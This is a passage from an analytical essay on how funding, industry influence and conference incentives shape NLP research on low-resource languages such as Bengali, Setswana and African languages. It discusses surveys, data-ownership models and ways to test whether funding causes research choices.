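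The survey also found that more than two-thirds of respondents had at least once gone without pay or authorship they were due, in some cases for more than a month's work. Respondents blamed a lack of funding partly on the idea that some languages matter less than others, and reported the problem in both universities and companies. A sense of duty to one's language can therefore keep a project going but also make the people doing the work easier to exploit.

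The researchers recruited through social media, mailing lists and online groups for language technology, so they reached people who were still in the field. Someone who wanted to work on Setswana but switched to English because no grant was available would probably not have answered. We would learn the most about the effect of incentives from the choices of people like that.

### The influence of companies

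Technology companies employ many of the people who write and judge research. Rogers and colleagues found that industry was the second-largest group, after university faculty, among authors, reviewers and chairs alike at ACL 2023. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) reports that industry's presence among authors in the field grew by 180 per cent between 2017 and 2022, and that companies also fund academics through grants and internships. About a fifth of the datasets, models and other products in the *Beyond Good Intentions* sample clearly belonged to large technology companies, even though many of the papers emphasised communities.

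CDT describes the usual commercial approach as "one model, all languages", and gives Google's 1,000 Languages Initiative as an example. Companies have a simple reason to work this way, because one system is easier to maintain than a thousand. Helm, Bella and colleagues add that companies came to see populous countries in Africa and South-East Asia as untapped markets.

Having many potential customers doesn't guarantee that a language is well served, though. Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers, including second-language speakers, yet Roy and Roy report that it accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of web content. They compare a major collection of Indian-language text, which has about 30 billion Bengali tokens (words or pieces of words), with an English collection of about 2 trillion, or about 67 times as many. The collections come from different projects, so the ratio is only a rough guide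 to the gap.

Roy and Roy trace the shortage to decades of decisions about funding and priorities. They also describe a cycle that continues without new decisions. A language with more text online gets better models, which attract more users and investment, and that produces more text. On this account, Bengali would lag behind English for a long time even if today's incentives were the same for both languages. Roy and Roy argue for this explanation but don't test it against others, such as differences in how much advertisers will pay to reach speakers of each language.

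Industry's presence also doesn't prove that companies led academics to focus on scaling. University researchers might have adopted large neural models anyway, because the models worked. Companies have also funded some things that communities use, including open models that the communities adapt for their own languages.

### Funders and their goals

International organisations often say that local people should own this work. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) describes its approach as "locally owned, globally supported". *Every Language Matters* (Klatte, Hradecky and colleagues, 2024) announced a four-month pilot programme for African languages, which universities, companies and community groups could apply to join. UNDP designed the programme with the Italian government while Italy held the presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies.

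Several goals were set before those partners joined. The programme was to speed up the development and adoption of AI in African languages, and the wider project aims at "large-scale digitization". Klatte and colleagues say that existing projects have not reached the scale needed to close the gap in AI performance. By contrast, they left models of community ownership for the partners to discuss. On the scale that Olewale and colleagues devised, a programme like this could reach Level 4 if the partners substantially changed its goals. If they only carried out those goals, the programme would, regardless of its slogan, be at Level 2 or 3.

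Nii Longdon Sowah of the University of Ghana, one of the writers, says that foreign-funded projects create most language datasets and rarely make them available to local people. Such a project can satisfy its funder by delivering a dataset, even if a developer in Accra cannot access it.

The supporters of African language work that Klatte and colleagues list have different interests. They include the Lacuna Fund (which pays for datasets), German and Canadian development bodies, the Mozilla Foundation's Common Voice, Google Research and OpenAI. Common Voice serves more than 130 language communities and releases its recordings under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose. This helps small developers with no money, but speakers can't refuse a use they dislike, whereas Te Hiku can. "Local ownership" could describe either arrangement, so funders should specify who can refuse a use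 of the data.

Other bodies influence priorities without funding much of the development. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, held its Language Technologies for All conference in Paris in 2019. Such a meeting can persuade governments and companies that more languages deserve support, but someone still has to find the money and choose which tools to build.

Funding from national and regional governments is the clearest exception to the pressure to scale. New Zealand's government has funded Te Hiku's research, and the European Union supports minority languages such as Breton. When a government sets money aside for one language, its supporters don't have to show that their work would raise an average across 200 languages. But few small languages have that backing.

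Conferences can also reward researchers for working on locally chosen problems. CDT describes shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem and usually publish their results. The AmericasNLP workshop set one on automatically creating teaching materials, a problem that came out of researchers' work with Mayan communities in Mexico. CDT acknowledges that careful work with communities takes a lot of resources, and suggests having people correct a language model's drafts when money is short.

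### Correlation and cause

Even when a field rewards scale and produces a lot of large-scale research, it is hard to show that the rewards caused the research, because researchers have other reasons to choose English and large models. English has more data, and a researcher who uses a standard English test can compare results with hundreds of earlier papers.

At ACL 2023, 3,881 authors gave China as their country and 2,608 gave the United States. Yet only 178 of the 7,906 papers in Barkhordar and colleagues' collection, which covers slightly later conferences, studied Chinese alone. A lack of data or knowledge doesn't explain this, because these researchers can read Chinese and there is plenty of Chinese text. A plausible reason they favour English is that they want to publish where most readers and reviewers expect it. Another is the convenience of existing English tests, and the counts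 can't separate the two.

New conference tracks might help to separate them. ACL introduced a track for linguistic diversity in 2023, and it received 18 direct submissions. The main conference accepted five, and Findings, a secondary publication, took four. So the track didn't immediately attract many papers, despite a good acceptance rate. One year is too short to judge, since a researcher may need several years to turn to a new language. The ACL's *Main Conference* page for 2026 lists tracks for low-resource methods and for multilinguality and language diversity, so the conference still invites this work. If tracks influence what people study, work on single languages should grow faster at conferences that have such tracks than at those that don't.

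The effect of funding would be easier to test. A funder that received more good proposals for single-language projects than it could afford could choose among them by lottery, then follow all the applicants for five years. If the unfunded applicants moved to multilingual models or to English while the funded ones stayed with their languages, funding would be the likely cause. If most of the unfunded applicants kept working on their languages anyway, perhaps unpaid, incentives would matter less than Helm, Bella and colleagues suppose.
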